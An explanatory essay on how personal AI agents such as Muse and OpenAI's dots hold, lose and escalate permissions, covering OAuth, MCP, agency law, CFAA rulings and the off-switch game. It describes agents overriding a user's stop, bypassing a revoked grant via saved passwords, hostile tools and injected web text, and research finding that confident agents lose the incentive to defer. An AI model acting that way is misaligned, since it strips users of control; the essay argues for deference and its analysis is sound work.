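# Revocation and Escalation Rules for the Permissions of Personal AI Agents

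## Personal AI agents and the permissions they hold

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person across that person's accounts and tools, often while the person is away. It runs on the same kind of language model as a chatbot, but it works in a loop, taking a step and using the result to choose the next one without waiting for a new prompt. To do this it needs permission to read mail, see a calendar, spend money or call other software. People withdraw these permissions, sometimes in the middle of a task. Some tools turn out to be malicious, and some companies change what they do with the data they hold. How an agent should respond to these events is a question for both engineering and law, and the answer depends a good deal on where the permission is held and how long it lasts.

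The user is the person the agent acts for. The agent provider is the company or project that supplies the agent and usually runs it. A service is a third party that holds the user's account or data, such as a mail host, a bank or a shop. A tool is outside software that the agent can call to read or do something.

In September 2026 Meta launched an agent called Muse in the United States. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that has its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud and its own browser, fills out forms, negotiates, and keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta has since opened Muse to adults in the UK, where users can connect it to email, calendars and shopping apps. Facebook, Instagram and Threads connect automatically if the user's accounts are in the same Accounts Centre.

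OpenAI followed at the end of September with agents it calls dots. Bonifacic (2026), in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, reported that users would soon be able to control several of them. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) describes, as one example, a dot that notices a $300 price drop on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Dots can use mail and calendars from Google, Microsoft and iCloud, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Global Reach of AI Agents Dots to ChatGPT Subscribers*. *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that they can reach more than 10,000 plug-ins and services.

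A dot also looks through permitted sources for useful news and saves private notes without being asked. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* describes this mode, drawing on OpenAI's help pages. The dot's research tools in this mode cannot directly send messages, change content through plug-ins or control a browser, and users cannot lift those limits with their own rules for the dot.

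OpenClaw, the third well-known agent of the period, is open-source software that people install on their own machines and talk to through messaging apps. No company manages the agent for the user, as Meta and OpenAI do with theirs, so the user makes many of the permission decisions that those companies make.

Suppose Ana, who is self-employed, sets up such an agent. It reads her mail and calendar. It pays household bills of up to €200 each from her bank account. Every Friday it collects the receipts in her mail and sends them to an expense tool that another company runs.

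### Connecting one account

Most connections of this kind use OAuth 2.0, a framework that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes OAuth as the de facto standard for delegated authorization on the internet.

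Ana starts in the agent provider's settings, where she picks her mail host. Her browser then opens the host's own sign-in page, so her password goes to the host and never to the agent. The host then shows a consent screen that names the program requesting access and lists the scopes it has asked for. Each scope states what the access covers. Reading mail is one scope, and sending it may be another. Users may not be able to choose scopes individually. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* says that users can connect fewer Google apps but must approve every permission requested for the apps they keep.

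When Ana approves, the host creates a grant, which is a record that she has allowed this agent this access. The host also sends back a one-time code, which the agent provider's software exchanges for two credentials. The first is an access token, which the software attaches to every request for Ana's mail and the host checks before answering. Access tokens are usually short-lived, often lasting about an hour, so a stolen one soon stops working. The second is a refresh token, which lasts far longer and is used only to obtain a new access token when the old one expires. The refresh token lets the agent read Ana's mail in March under an approval she gave in October.

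Revocation is the deliberate withdrawal of a grant before it would have ended on its own. If Ana revokes the grant at her mail host, the refresh token stops working, though an access token that was already issued may keep working for a while.

Chen and colleagues point out that scopes are coarse. A program either has a scope or does not, and an ordinary scope cannot include a rate limit, a cap on data volume or a restriction to certain hours. Ana's €200 limit cannot be written into one either. The OAuth extension Rich Authorization Requests lets a program ask for something more structured, such as a payment of a stated amount, but Ana's bank has to support it. If the bank does not, its grant covers payments in general, and the limit exists only in the agent provider's software.

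The consent screen also works less well when the agent is slow. In an example from Chen and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic. On Tuesday afternoon, a prompt asks for permission to book a park and write to her calendar. Nothing links the prompt to Monday's request, so she could easily mistake it for phishing. She can grant or deny permission, but she cannot ask which park it is or whether there is a fee.

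Some access does not come from a permission granted to the agent. Dots can sign in to websites with passwords that the user keeps in a manager such as 1Password, and a website that receives the right password generally treats the visitor as the user. The website has no separate scope or token for the agent that could be narrowed or canceled. To block the agent on the website's side, the user would have to change the password or end the session.

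### How an agent finds and calls tools

The expense tool reaches Ana's agent by another route, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting language models to outside software. The tool's maker runs an MCP server. When the agent's software connects, it requests a list of tools and receives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it takes. The software gives the model this list along with the user's request. If Ana has asked for her receipts to go to her expense account, the model picks the tool whose description fits and fills in the inputs. The software then sends the call to the server and passes the result back to the model. Much of the protocol's appeal is that nobody has to program the agent for each tool. This also means that the agent chooses tools based on descriptions that their makers wrote and can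 later change.

Such tools can do more than look things up. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* mentions actions that write and modify data in a company's systems. MCP has its own authorization specification, built on OAuth 2.1. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), distinguishes the list of available tools, which determines what an agent can invoke, from authorization, which governs what it is allowed to invoke. The survey adds that permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next. Ana's agent may have permission to open a receipt in her mailbox and still need separate permission to send it to the expense company.

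### Three places where one permission can exist

Ana's permission for her agent to read her mail can exist in three places, though she would probably call it one permission. Her mail host holds the grant. Her agent provider holds an approval setting, which determines whether the agent must ask before it uses the access. The agent's conversation or memory contains an instruction, such as "go through my inbox for receipts every Friday".

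ChatGPT's app permission settings are separate from the access a user grants at the connected service. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four options that a user may see: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. Changing the option does not disconnect the app or revoke access the user has already granted at the service. OpenAI also treats memory as separate from these settings.

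| Where Ana makes the change | What she does | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| The mail host's grant | Removes the agent from her account's list of connected apps | The provider's setting still allows reading; the Friday instruction is still in memory |
| The agent provider's approval setting | Switches mail from "allow reading" to "always ask" | The grant and the refresh token still work |
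| The conversation or memory | Tells the agent to leave her mail alone | The grant and the setting both still permit reading |

Conversely, an agent's settings can also allow an action that the underlying grant does not. OpenAI's help page on Google apps covers the case in which an action is on in ChatGPT but the Google scope it needs lacks approval. The request then runs into Google's authorization requirements.

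Some of these records constrain the agent more reliably than others. The mail host will refuse a request without a valid token, whatever the agent's model has concluded. An approval setting holds as long as the provider's software enforces it. Ordinary people are most likely to say they have changed their minds in conversation, but an instruction given there holds only as far as the model follows it, and the model may misread it or lose track of it during a long task.

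An agent's memory can also be the hardest place to inspect. Search Engine Journal reported at launch that users could not view or edit a dot's individual memories, and that disconnecting an app did not erase what the dot had saved from it. Approval settings may also reach further than the user expects, because dots share their plug-in permissions with ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex, so a choice made for one product applies to the others.

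On a personal computer, the operating system plays the role of the service. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* recounts a dispute in which Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, reported that Muse had watched notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages, without specific permission. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone replied that a user would have to turn on both Apple's Full Disk Access and a Messages connector in Muse. Aten said he had granted neither. They disagree about whether two settings were on, one recorded by Apple and the other by Meta, and a user has no single page on which to check both.

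### Muse's permission design

Meta has described its arrangement in some detail, and it is a useful example of what a large provider currently offers. The description below is Meta's own account.

Muse needs the user's approval for every purchase. For other tasks, Meta says, the user can choose whether Muse can act without asking each time and how long that permission lasts. Muse can also have partial access, such as permission to read email but not send it. Before sending a message or buying something, Muse shows the user what it is about to do and waits.

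A second agent, the Sentinel, runs on the same virtual machine but is separated from Muse at the system level. According to Meta, nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it, and the Sentinel asks the user for permission when needed. Muse can use passwords and payment details kept in a separate store without the model seeing them. If the user connects email, Muse ignores one-time codes and password-reset links, since anyone who can read a reset link can often take over the account.

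Muse also keeps a record of what it has done, what it plans to do, and every permission the user has approved. The user can look through the record, ask Muse what it has access to, or disconnect a service at any time.

The separate checker is probably the most valuable part of this, because a model that has misread an instruction or been fooled by a malicious web page can't reliably check its own next step. But the Sentinel compares actions with the recorded permissions, so a harmful action can pass if the permission is too broad. Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator whose Muse gave a buyer his home address, traced the disclosure to "always allow" permissions he himself had granted.

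Approval of each purchase has a different limitation, because OAuth has no standard for producing or checking proof that a user agreed to one concrete action, such as booking a particular park for $25 on a particular date. Chen and colleagues distinguish this proof from the general authority in a token. Meta holds Muse's record of an approval, and a shop therefore has no common way to verify it before taking the money. Meta reduces the exposure in another way. Its payment partner Link issues a one-time card number for a purchase, so the shop never holds the real one.

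### Three events, and two meanings of escalation

Ana's arrangement works well for some months. Then one of three things happens.

A user revokes her agent's access to her email after it has found two unpaid bills there and started gathering the week's receipts. The agent still has access to her bank account and the bills are still due, but she has said nothing about either.

The expense tool may also turn out to be hostile, either because its maker designed it to work against Ana or because someone has taken it over. Ana may not know this, and she hasn't withdrawn any permissions. Her agent may be the first to see a sign that something is wrong, while it still has valid permission to keep sending receipts.

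The mail host might also change its terms and begin using the text of messages for advertising. Ana's grant would have the same scope and every token would still work, but the host would be using her data in a way she did not have in mind when she connected the account.

In each case the agent has to decide whether to stop, continue or ask Ana. Asking her is escalation, which means passing a decision to a person. Privilege escalation, a computer security term, has nearly the opposite meaning. It happens when a program gains permissions beyond those it started with, often through an attack. A single task can involve both. In another example from Chen and colleagues, Diana asks a desktop agent to clean up her downloads folder, and the agent, trying to be helpful, also starts clearing system-wide caches, which requires higher privileges. Chen and colleagues would have the agent request those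 privileges when it needs them instead of holding them all the time. The request would go through a secure mechanism that requires the user's approval, so the agent would have to escalate to Diana before gaining privileges.

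## Who can withdraw a permission and when the withdrawal counts

A withdrawn permission can be hard to handle, even though it looks like the easiest of the three events because someone has told the agent no. Ana can mean several things by "stop", and other people can stop her agent too. The agent also usually learns of a withdrawal some time after it happens.

### Revocation and its neighbors

Revocation deliberately ends a grant early, and the agent can then regain that access only through a new grant. People often use the same words for five other events.

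| Event | Ana's case | What has to happen before the agent can act again |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | She removes the agent from the connected apps at her mail host | She approves a new grant |
| Expiry | She allowed calendar access until June 30, and the date passes | She renews the grant or approves a new one |
| Suspension | She pauses bill payments while she disputes a charge with her bank | She lifts the pause, and the old grant works again |
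| Narrowing a scope | She lets the agent see when she is busy but no longer what her appointments are | She approves the wider scope again; the narrower access continues meanwhile |
| Canceling one task | She calls off this Friday's receipt collection | Nothing; next Friday's collection goes ahead |
| Refusing one action | She rejects a €180 payment to a plumber when the agent proposes it | Nothing; the agent can still propose other payments |

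If Ana refuses a €180 payment to the plumber and the agent treats this as a revocation, it will stop paying her other bills too. The opposite mistake is to treat a revocation as a refusal, in which case the agent will ask again next week or look for another way to get the same result. A refusal still covers a little more than the exact request. After Ana refuses the €180 payment, the agent should not propose two payments of €90 for the same job.

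In practice, narrowing a permission often requires revoking it. If a host lists each connected app as a single entry, Ana can't turn off just one scope, so she has to revoke the whole grant and approve a smaller one. A permission with an expiry date ends without anyone having to act, and both sides know the date from the start. In some fields, the law limits how long consent can last.

### Notice in the law of agency

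Lawyers worked on the question of when a withdrawal counts long before it came up in software. The law of agency governs a person (the agent) who acts for another (the principal). The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) is the standard summary of the American common law on the subject, and its sections 3.06 to 3.11 cover how an agent's authority ends.

An agent has actual authority when she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to act. Section 3.06 lists the ways this authority can end, including death, loss of capacity, agreement, changed circumstances and revocation. Under section 3.10, the principal revokes by words or conduct directed at the agent, and the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. A principal who promised not to revoke can still do so, though he may owe damages for breaking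 the promise. The main exception is a power that secures a debt, such as a lender's power to sell collateral.

Suppose Ana employs a human bookkeeper, Tomás, and on Monday she mails a letter ending his authority to pay her bills. He pays the electricity bill on Tuesday, and the letter arrives on Wednesday. Tuesday's payment was within his authority because the letter had not yet reached him. If the revocation had counted from Monday, Tomás would have acted without authority through no fault of his own, and an agent who claims authority he lacks can owe damages to the outsider who relied on him. Ana chose to mail the letter when she could have phoned, so under the rule she bears the risk of a slow message. The Restatement extends the same protection to an agent whose principal has died (section 3.07). Older law generally ended the authority at the moment of death, whether or not the agent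 had heard.

A person has notice of a fact if he knows it, has reason to know it, or has received an effective notification of it, so Tomás cannot prolong his authority by leaving the envelope unopened. Under section 3.09, authority can also lapse without a message, once the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action. If Tomás learns that the company behind an invoice is a fraud, he can't defend the payment by saying that Ana never told him to stop.

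A separate rule protects outsiders who reasonably believe that a permission still stands. For years Ana has let Tomás buy stationery on her account at a local shop. She tells Tomás he is dismissed but doesn't tell the shop, and the next day he orders €90 of paper in her name. He no longer has actual authority, but he still has apparent authority, because Ana's conduct led the shop to reasonably believe that he acts for her. Ana has to pay. Under Section 3.11, the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably hold that belief. Ana could have ended it by phoning the shop to say she had dismissed him.

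### How far the rules carry over to software

A comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, because only a person can legally be an agent. The rules on notice therefore don't apply directly to Ana's AI agent. The reasons behind those rules still apply to some parts of the agent, but not all.

Tomás has an excuse because he had no control over the mail, but an agent provider controls how a change on its settings page reaches its model. Suppose Ana presses "disconnect" at 10:00 and the model, busy with a long task, does not check the setting until 10:20. The provider is then more like a company whose mailroom delays a letter. Agency law generally treats a company as notified once a message reaches someone whose job is to receive it. By that reasoning, the provider has notice at 10:00 and is responsible for what the agent does over the next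 twenty minutes. The same should hold if Ana types "stop reading my mail" into the chat, because the provider invited her to give instructions there.

IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* describes a proposed class action, filed on November 27, 2026, over a switch of this kind in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Two California residents allege that Comet kept sending Perplexity the full address of each page they visited after they had switched off its access to browsing history. No court has ruled on this. If the allegation is true, Perplexity could hardly claim that it was unaware of the withdrawal, since the switch was its own, and the dispute would probably shift to what Perplexity had promised the switch would cover.

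A withdrawal is harder to detect when the user makes it outside the agent provider's settings. If Ana removes the agent's access at her mail host, the provider may not learn of it until the host rejects the agent's next request. An outage or an expired token can also cause a rejection, so the agent can suspect a revocation but not be sure of one. It should stop using the mailbox and find out why the request was rejected. It should not sign in through the browser with Ana's saved password, because that would bypass the withdrawal if she had made one.

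The nearest software equivalent of apparent authority is a token that still works after Ana withdraws her permission. She approved the grant, which gives the operator of a service that receives the token reason to believe she authorised the request. The stationery shop could not phone Ana before every sale, but a service can check a token with its issuer in a fraction of a second, so the operator's belief stays reasonable only while there is good cause not to check. A plumber who gets a booking from Ana's email address is much more like the shop, because he has nothing to check. If a court sees the agent as Ana's instrument, it may treat the booking as her own act, and she might then be unable to argue that the agent lacked authority.

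### Who can withdraw

Ana's agent can access her mailbox only if Ana approves it, her agent provider keeps the connection running, and the mail host accepts the requests. Any one of the three can therefore end the access.

Ana has the broadest power to withdraw permissions. She can withdraw any permission she gave, or any part of one, even if the agent thinks the withdrawal is a mistake, because her power would be of little use if it required the agent's agreement.

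The agent provider can drop a connection from its product. This is similar to renunciation in agency law, where an agent gives up his authority by telling the principal. Providers should tell their users too, because otherwise Ana will assume that her bills are still getting paid.

A service can refuse requests to its own systems, but it has no say over what the agent does for Ana elsewhere. Similarly, if Ana's partner Ben co-owns her bank account, he can object to the agent's use of that account but not to its use of her mailbox.

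### When the user says yes and the service says no

American courts have handled disputes between services and users over agents mostly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute. It punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. It remains unsettled whose authorization matters when a user's account is on a service's computer.

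The leading case supporting a service's power to withdraw permission is *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), generally known as Facebook v. Power Ventures, from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Power, a rival social networking company, had used Facebook members' data to send messages promoting its own site. The members had agreed by clicking a button marked "Yes, I do!". Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter on December 1, 2008 and blocked its internet address, but Power carried on. The court accepted that the members' consent might have been enough at first, but according to Mondaq's *The Law and Business of Social Media* (2016), it stopped being enough once Facebook expressly revoked permission.

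The judges compared Power to someone who wants to borrow a friend's jewelry from a safe deposit box. In the version given in the commentary *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc* (2016), the friend has agreed, but the borrower arrives at the bank with a shotgun and the bank wants him off the premises, so he now needs permission from both the friend and the bank.

The same judgment limits what counts as a withdrawal by a service. Fenwick's *Accessing a Website After Receiving a Cease and Desist Letter* quotes the court's view that a breach of a website's terms of use, without more, cannot create liability under the CFAA. Access after an explicit revocation can create liability. This is close to the agency rule, because a letter addressed to Power gives it notice in a way that a clause in the terms does not.

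Amazon v. Perplexity tested the rule on an AI agent. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional assistant that shops on the user's instructions. It takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives directions for the next step. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not allowed to use the store. Perplexity declined to add the browser label that would have let Amazon recognize the assistant and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, and on March 9, 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she reasoned Amazon had not authorized the access, whatever its customers had permitted. Weld's *9th Circ. Pauses Ban On Perplexity Bot's Amazon Shopping*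 (2026) reports that the appeals court put her order on hold about a week later.

On August 4, the Ninth Circuit threw out the order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). The panel concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, and it did not decide whether Amazon's refusal overrides the user's permission. The statute applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, because every request came from the user's own browser. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers were steering the assistant and its actions were therefore Perplexity's (Mondaq, *Web Scraping Digest*), but the judges were not persuaded. They also worried that Amazon's reading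 could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for using an AI browser.

The 2026 decision leaves Power Ventures standing. Ropes & Gray point out that the 2016 court focused on authorization and assumed that Power itself was the party gaining access. The 2026 panel also wrote that it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and a footnote leaves Amazon free to restrict access through its terms of service.

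Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, and the court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. In the latest ruling, from the start of December, a California federal judge trimmed the amended suit but let Amazon pursue its claims over the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether Amazon should win those claims.

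Meanwhile, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon from its Muse agent, that Meta declined, and that Amazon began blocking Muse on September 20. Customers shopping through Muse saw a notice that continued access by an unauthorized agent broke conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to. Meta may be at greater legal risk than Perplexity was, because Muse browses from a virtual machine in Meta's cloud and the August ruling depended on the user's own device contacting Amazon. Ropes & Gray warn that the result could be different if the agent contacts the other company's servers directly.

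A contract claim can succeed even when a CFAA claim fails. Ropes & Gray note that LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ under the CFAA, but later obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Amazon's contract, however, is usually with the customer, so if Ana's agent shops where the terms forbid it, Ana is the one in breach. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, asks where Perplexity's users stand legally if Perplexity itself is not liable.

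### The case for a right to delegate

Zhang and Xu (2026) argue in *Delegation Rights* that users should have some protection against a service's veto. They start from the premise that the agent has no interests of its own. Ana may already search the shop and place orders by hand, and the agent only changes how she does it. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use privileges she already has. She must be able to revoke this authority, she remains the account holder throughout, and the proxy can do only what she could do herself. The right would not cover general scraping or getting around security controls.

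Their economic argument concerns the hold-up problem. After a user has spent time setting up her agent and the provider has spent money making it work well on a particular site, the site can demand a larger share of the benefit by threatening to shut the agent out. Users and providers foresee this and invest less.

The model divides the benefit by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds over all the orders in which the parties could join. For example, an agent might create €90 of value a year when Ana, the provider and the shop all cooperate. If the shop can veto the agent, no two of them can produce anything without the third, and each gets €30. If Ana has a right to delegate, she and the provider can still produce, say, €60 without the shop. The shop then gets €10, and Ana and the provider get €40 each, which gives them more reason to invest.

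An unconditional right has drawbacks, as Zhang and Xu acknowledge. An agent's provider does not bear all the harm the agent may do. Automated visits can overload a site and make fraud harder to detect. In a messaging app, the agent also reads messages from other people who never agreed to that. Zhang and Xu therefore expect the case for delegation to be stronger in shopping than in closed social networks.

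According to Constantin, Amazon's more specific complaints about Muse are that the agent does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords. Banks, at least, also worry about liability. In the EU, a bank must generally refund a payment that its customer did not authorize, and an agent's mistake can leave the bank arguing about whether the customer authorized the payment. Services also have more self-interested motives. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity's retort that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising.

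Identification seems to me the hardest demand to resist, because a service that can't tell Ana's agent from a thief with her password can't protect her from the thief. But a service that can recognize agents can also exclude all of them, which gives providers a reason not to identify theirs. Zhang and Xu propose giving protected access to agents that pass checks on authorization, security, audit records and request rates, so that a service could no longer refuse them merely for being automated. Services could still refuse agents that failed. Their simulations support this arrangement, but they chose the parameter values for illustration. Certification could also be hard for OpenClaw and similar projects, because there is no company behind each installation to apply for it.

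No such scheme protects Ana yet, so her agent should treat a service's explicit refusal as final for that service, tell her about it, and offer to try another shop or leave the purchase to her. It should not pose as a person, because that would risk her account over a legal dispute she never chose, and she can still buy the item herself.

### Unclear and doubtful stop orders

Ana writes one morning, "leave my email alone today". This is best read as suspending the agent's access to her email until midnight her time, rather than revoking it, because "today" implies that the agent may resume tomorrow. The suspension covers everything the agent does with her email, including scheduled tasks, but doesn't affect its access to her bank and calendar. It is less clear whether the agent may go through today's messages tomorrow. She may have wanted some quiet, or she may be expecting a letter she would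 rather nobody else saw, and a short question the next morning would be little trouble. The provider's software should record the pause as a setting with an end time, so that it doesn't depend on the model's memory.

Ben and Ana share a bank account. She set up the agent's payments from it, and he tells the bank to stop them. One holder's objection should be enough to suspend the agent's use of the account, because the agent is spending that person's money too. Restarting it should take the agreement of both. Many joint accounts let either holder pay bills alone, so Ana could argue that her permission should count as much as Ben's objection, but a payment is harder to undo than a delay. Ben could use this rule against Ana if the two are separating, though she can still make the payments herself to the extent the bank's own rules allow.

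The third case is a message from an unknown number: "It's Ana, I've lost my phone, stop all payments." It might be from Ana or from a stranger. The agent can compare the two mistakes it might make. Let *p* be the probability that the message is genuine, *S* the cost of stopping when it is false, and *C* the cost of carrying on when it is real. Stopping is the better choice when

*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *S*, or equivalently *p* > *S* / (*S* + *C*).

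If a needless stop costs Ana a €15 late fee and a missed one lets through a €200 payment she wanted to prevent, the agent should stop whenever *p*, the probability that the order is really hers, is above 15/215, or about 7 percent. If a message from the same number asks the agent to raise her payment limit to €5,000, obeying a forged request could cost €5,000, while refusing a real one would again cost €15. The agent should agree only if it is more than 99.7 percent sure that the request is hers. An order to stop therefore needs much less proof of identity than a grant does. Banks treat lost cards in roughly this way. They block a card after a few questions but mail the new one only to the address on file.

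Since anyone could then switch off Ana's agent, a doubtful stop order should suspend the agent's access and delete nothing. Suppose instead that the order made the agent delete its grants, its memory and her standing instructions, and that rebuilding them cost her €400 of working time. The threshold in the first example would rise from 7 percent to about 67 percent, and the agent would have to ignore many genuine calls for help. After a suspension, the agent tells Ana through a channel it already trusts, and she can lift the suspension by signing in as usual. Lifting it requires the same proof as a grant because it restores access.

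Most nuisance messages fall below even a 7 percent threshold. If a web page or marketing email says "stop all payments", the agent should treat that as part of the text it is reading, not as an order from Ana. The agent should also trust a channel less after one false alarm. Otherwise, a persistent stranger could keep the agent paused for weeks, at a cost of €15 each time.

Some work is dangerous to interrupt. If the agent watches Ana's bank account for fraud, a thief has good reason to send it a stop order before taking any money. Because the order may be Ana's, the agent must stop reading the account, but it can immediately tell her, on every channel it has, that the account is now unmonitored.

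## Why an agent should stop when it disagrees, and how it should stop

Sometimes an order to stop clearly comes from Ana, but the agent has good reason to think it is a mistake. She might revoke its access to her bank account on the evening a bill is due, apparently having forgotten the bill. The agent should not pay anyway and explain afterwards, though a human assistant might be tempted to. The best-known argument for this comes from a small mathematical model.

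### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a game between a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot is considering an action. It can act without giving the human a chance to object, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action is worth *U* to her, where nothing happening is worth zero. The robot wants *U* to be as high as possible but does not know what it is.

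The same structure fits permissions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) emphasizes that the game covers any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human. When Ana revokes a grant she presses the switch, and an agent that finds a way to carry on has disabled it. The argument for obeying her has four premises:

1. The agent acts for Ana's benefit and has no stake of its own in the action.
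2. It is not certain that the action is good for her.
3. Whether she stops the action depends on whether it is good for her, and she judges this reasonably well.
4. The agent has no better way to find out than to let her decide.

If Ana always judges correctly, she allows the action when *U* is above zero and stops it when *U* is below zero. Leaving the decision to her is then worth E[max(*U*, 0)], the average of *U* or zero, whichever is larger in each case. An agent that decides alone gets only max(E[*U*], 0), because it must make one choice for all the cases it can't tell apart. The first amount is never smaller than the second, and it is strictly larger whenever the agent gives some probability to both a positive and a negative *U*.

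Suppose, with invented numbers, that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting without Ana is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Deferring to her is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Even though the agent is 80 percent sure the action is good, letting her decide is worth four times as much as acting without her.

Ana sometimes makes mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that she gets it wrong, either by stopping a good action or by allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth 8(1 − *e*) − 6*e*, or 8 − 14*e*. Acting alone is worth 2, so the agent does better without her only if *e* is above about 0.43, which is close to the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss.

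Those figures apply before Ana has decided, and her decision to stop an action is evidence that it was bad. With *e* at 0.1, she stops a good action in 8 percent of all cases (0.8 × 0.1) and a bad one in 18 percent (0.2 × 0.9). So when she stops an action, the chance that it was good is 8/26, or about 31 percent, and carrying on has an expected value of about −17.7.

| How often Ana errs | Value of deferring (acting alone is worth 2) | Chance the action is good, once she has stopped it | Expected value of carrying on anyway |
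|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 0% | −30 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 31% | −17.7 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 63% | −4.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 80% | +2 |

In the 30 percent row, the action is more likely to be good than bad, but carrying on loses on average because the bad outcome is three times the size of the good one. An agent that reasons "I was 80 percent sure, so I should finish" ignores Ana's stop, which is the best evidence it has. In the last row, Ana decides purely by chance, so the agent learns nothing from a stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch pressed at random to a lightning strike, which gives the robot no reason to prefer waiting.

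### An agent that is sure of itself

The weak point is the second premise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of what the human wants will leave the switch alone only if she never errs. They also give a formula for the case in which the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

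*σ*² × E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*).

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, and *π*′ is its slope, which is steep when small differences in value change her decision. *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from her judgment, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. As the robot becomes more certain, *σ*² shrinks and the gain disappears, so waiting becomes a loss if she still sometimes overrules it by mistake.

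That is sometimes the right answer. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But an overconfident agent will treat Ana like the toddler. If the agent's confidence in the earlier example rises from 80 to 99 percent, it stops deferring once Ana's error rate reaches about 3 percent, instead of 43. Ana is still wrong a tenth of the time, so carrying on against her order now appears to be worth +6.7. If the agent's confidence should have stayed at 80 percent, the true figure is still −17.7.

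Later work has questioned the other premises. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a human and an AI who each see only part of the situation. It finds that an AI that sees everything the human sees has no incentive to defer. Ana's agent reads her mail, her calendar and her bank statements, so it comes closer to that position than most machines do. The paper also shows that trying to restore the incentive by giving the human more information or the AI less can backfire. Milli and colleagues, whose work *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes, found that when people are not perfectly rational, an agent that infers their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions.

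An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Some researchers have tried to make agents corrigible through utility indifference, which doesn't rely on the agent's doubts. As *Human Control* (2023) describes it, the designer gives the agent one utility function for its normal task and another for shutdown, and adds a carefully tuned compensating reward so that the agent gains nothing by seeking or avoiding shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that this achieves indifference at most, so the agent has no reason to keep the off switch working.

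A simpler response is to require the agent to obey a withdrawal whatever its own estimate. If the agent's 99 percent confidence is justified and Ana errs a tenth of the time, deferring to her loses 0.72 per decision on average. If the true figure is 80 percent, deferring gains 4.6. The rule is therefore better on average when more than about 14 percent of the agent's near-certain judgments are overconfident in this way. We should probably assume at least that much overconfidence in language models that act on web pages and strangers' emails. A malicious message that convinces the agent a payment is urgent will also convince it that Ana's order to stop is a mistake, so its confidence can be highest when she most needs to overrule it.

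Designers could try to make the agent less confident in its estimates, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent with too little confidence becomes ineffective. If the agent instead follows a fixed rule to stop when Ana tells it to, it can plan her week with as much confidence as the evidence allows.

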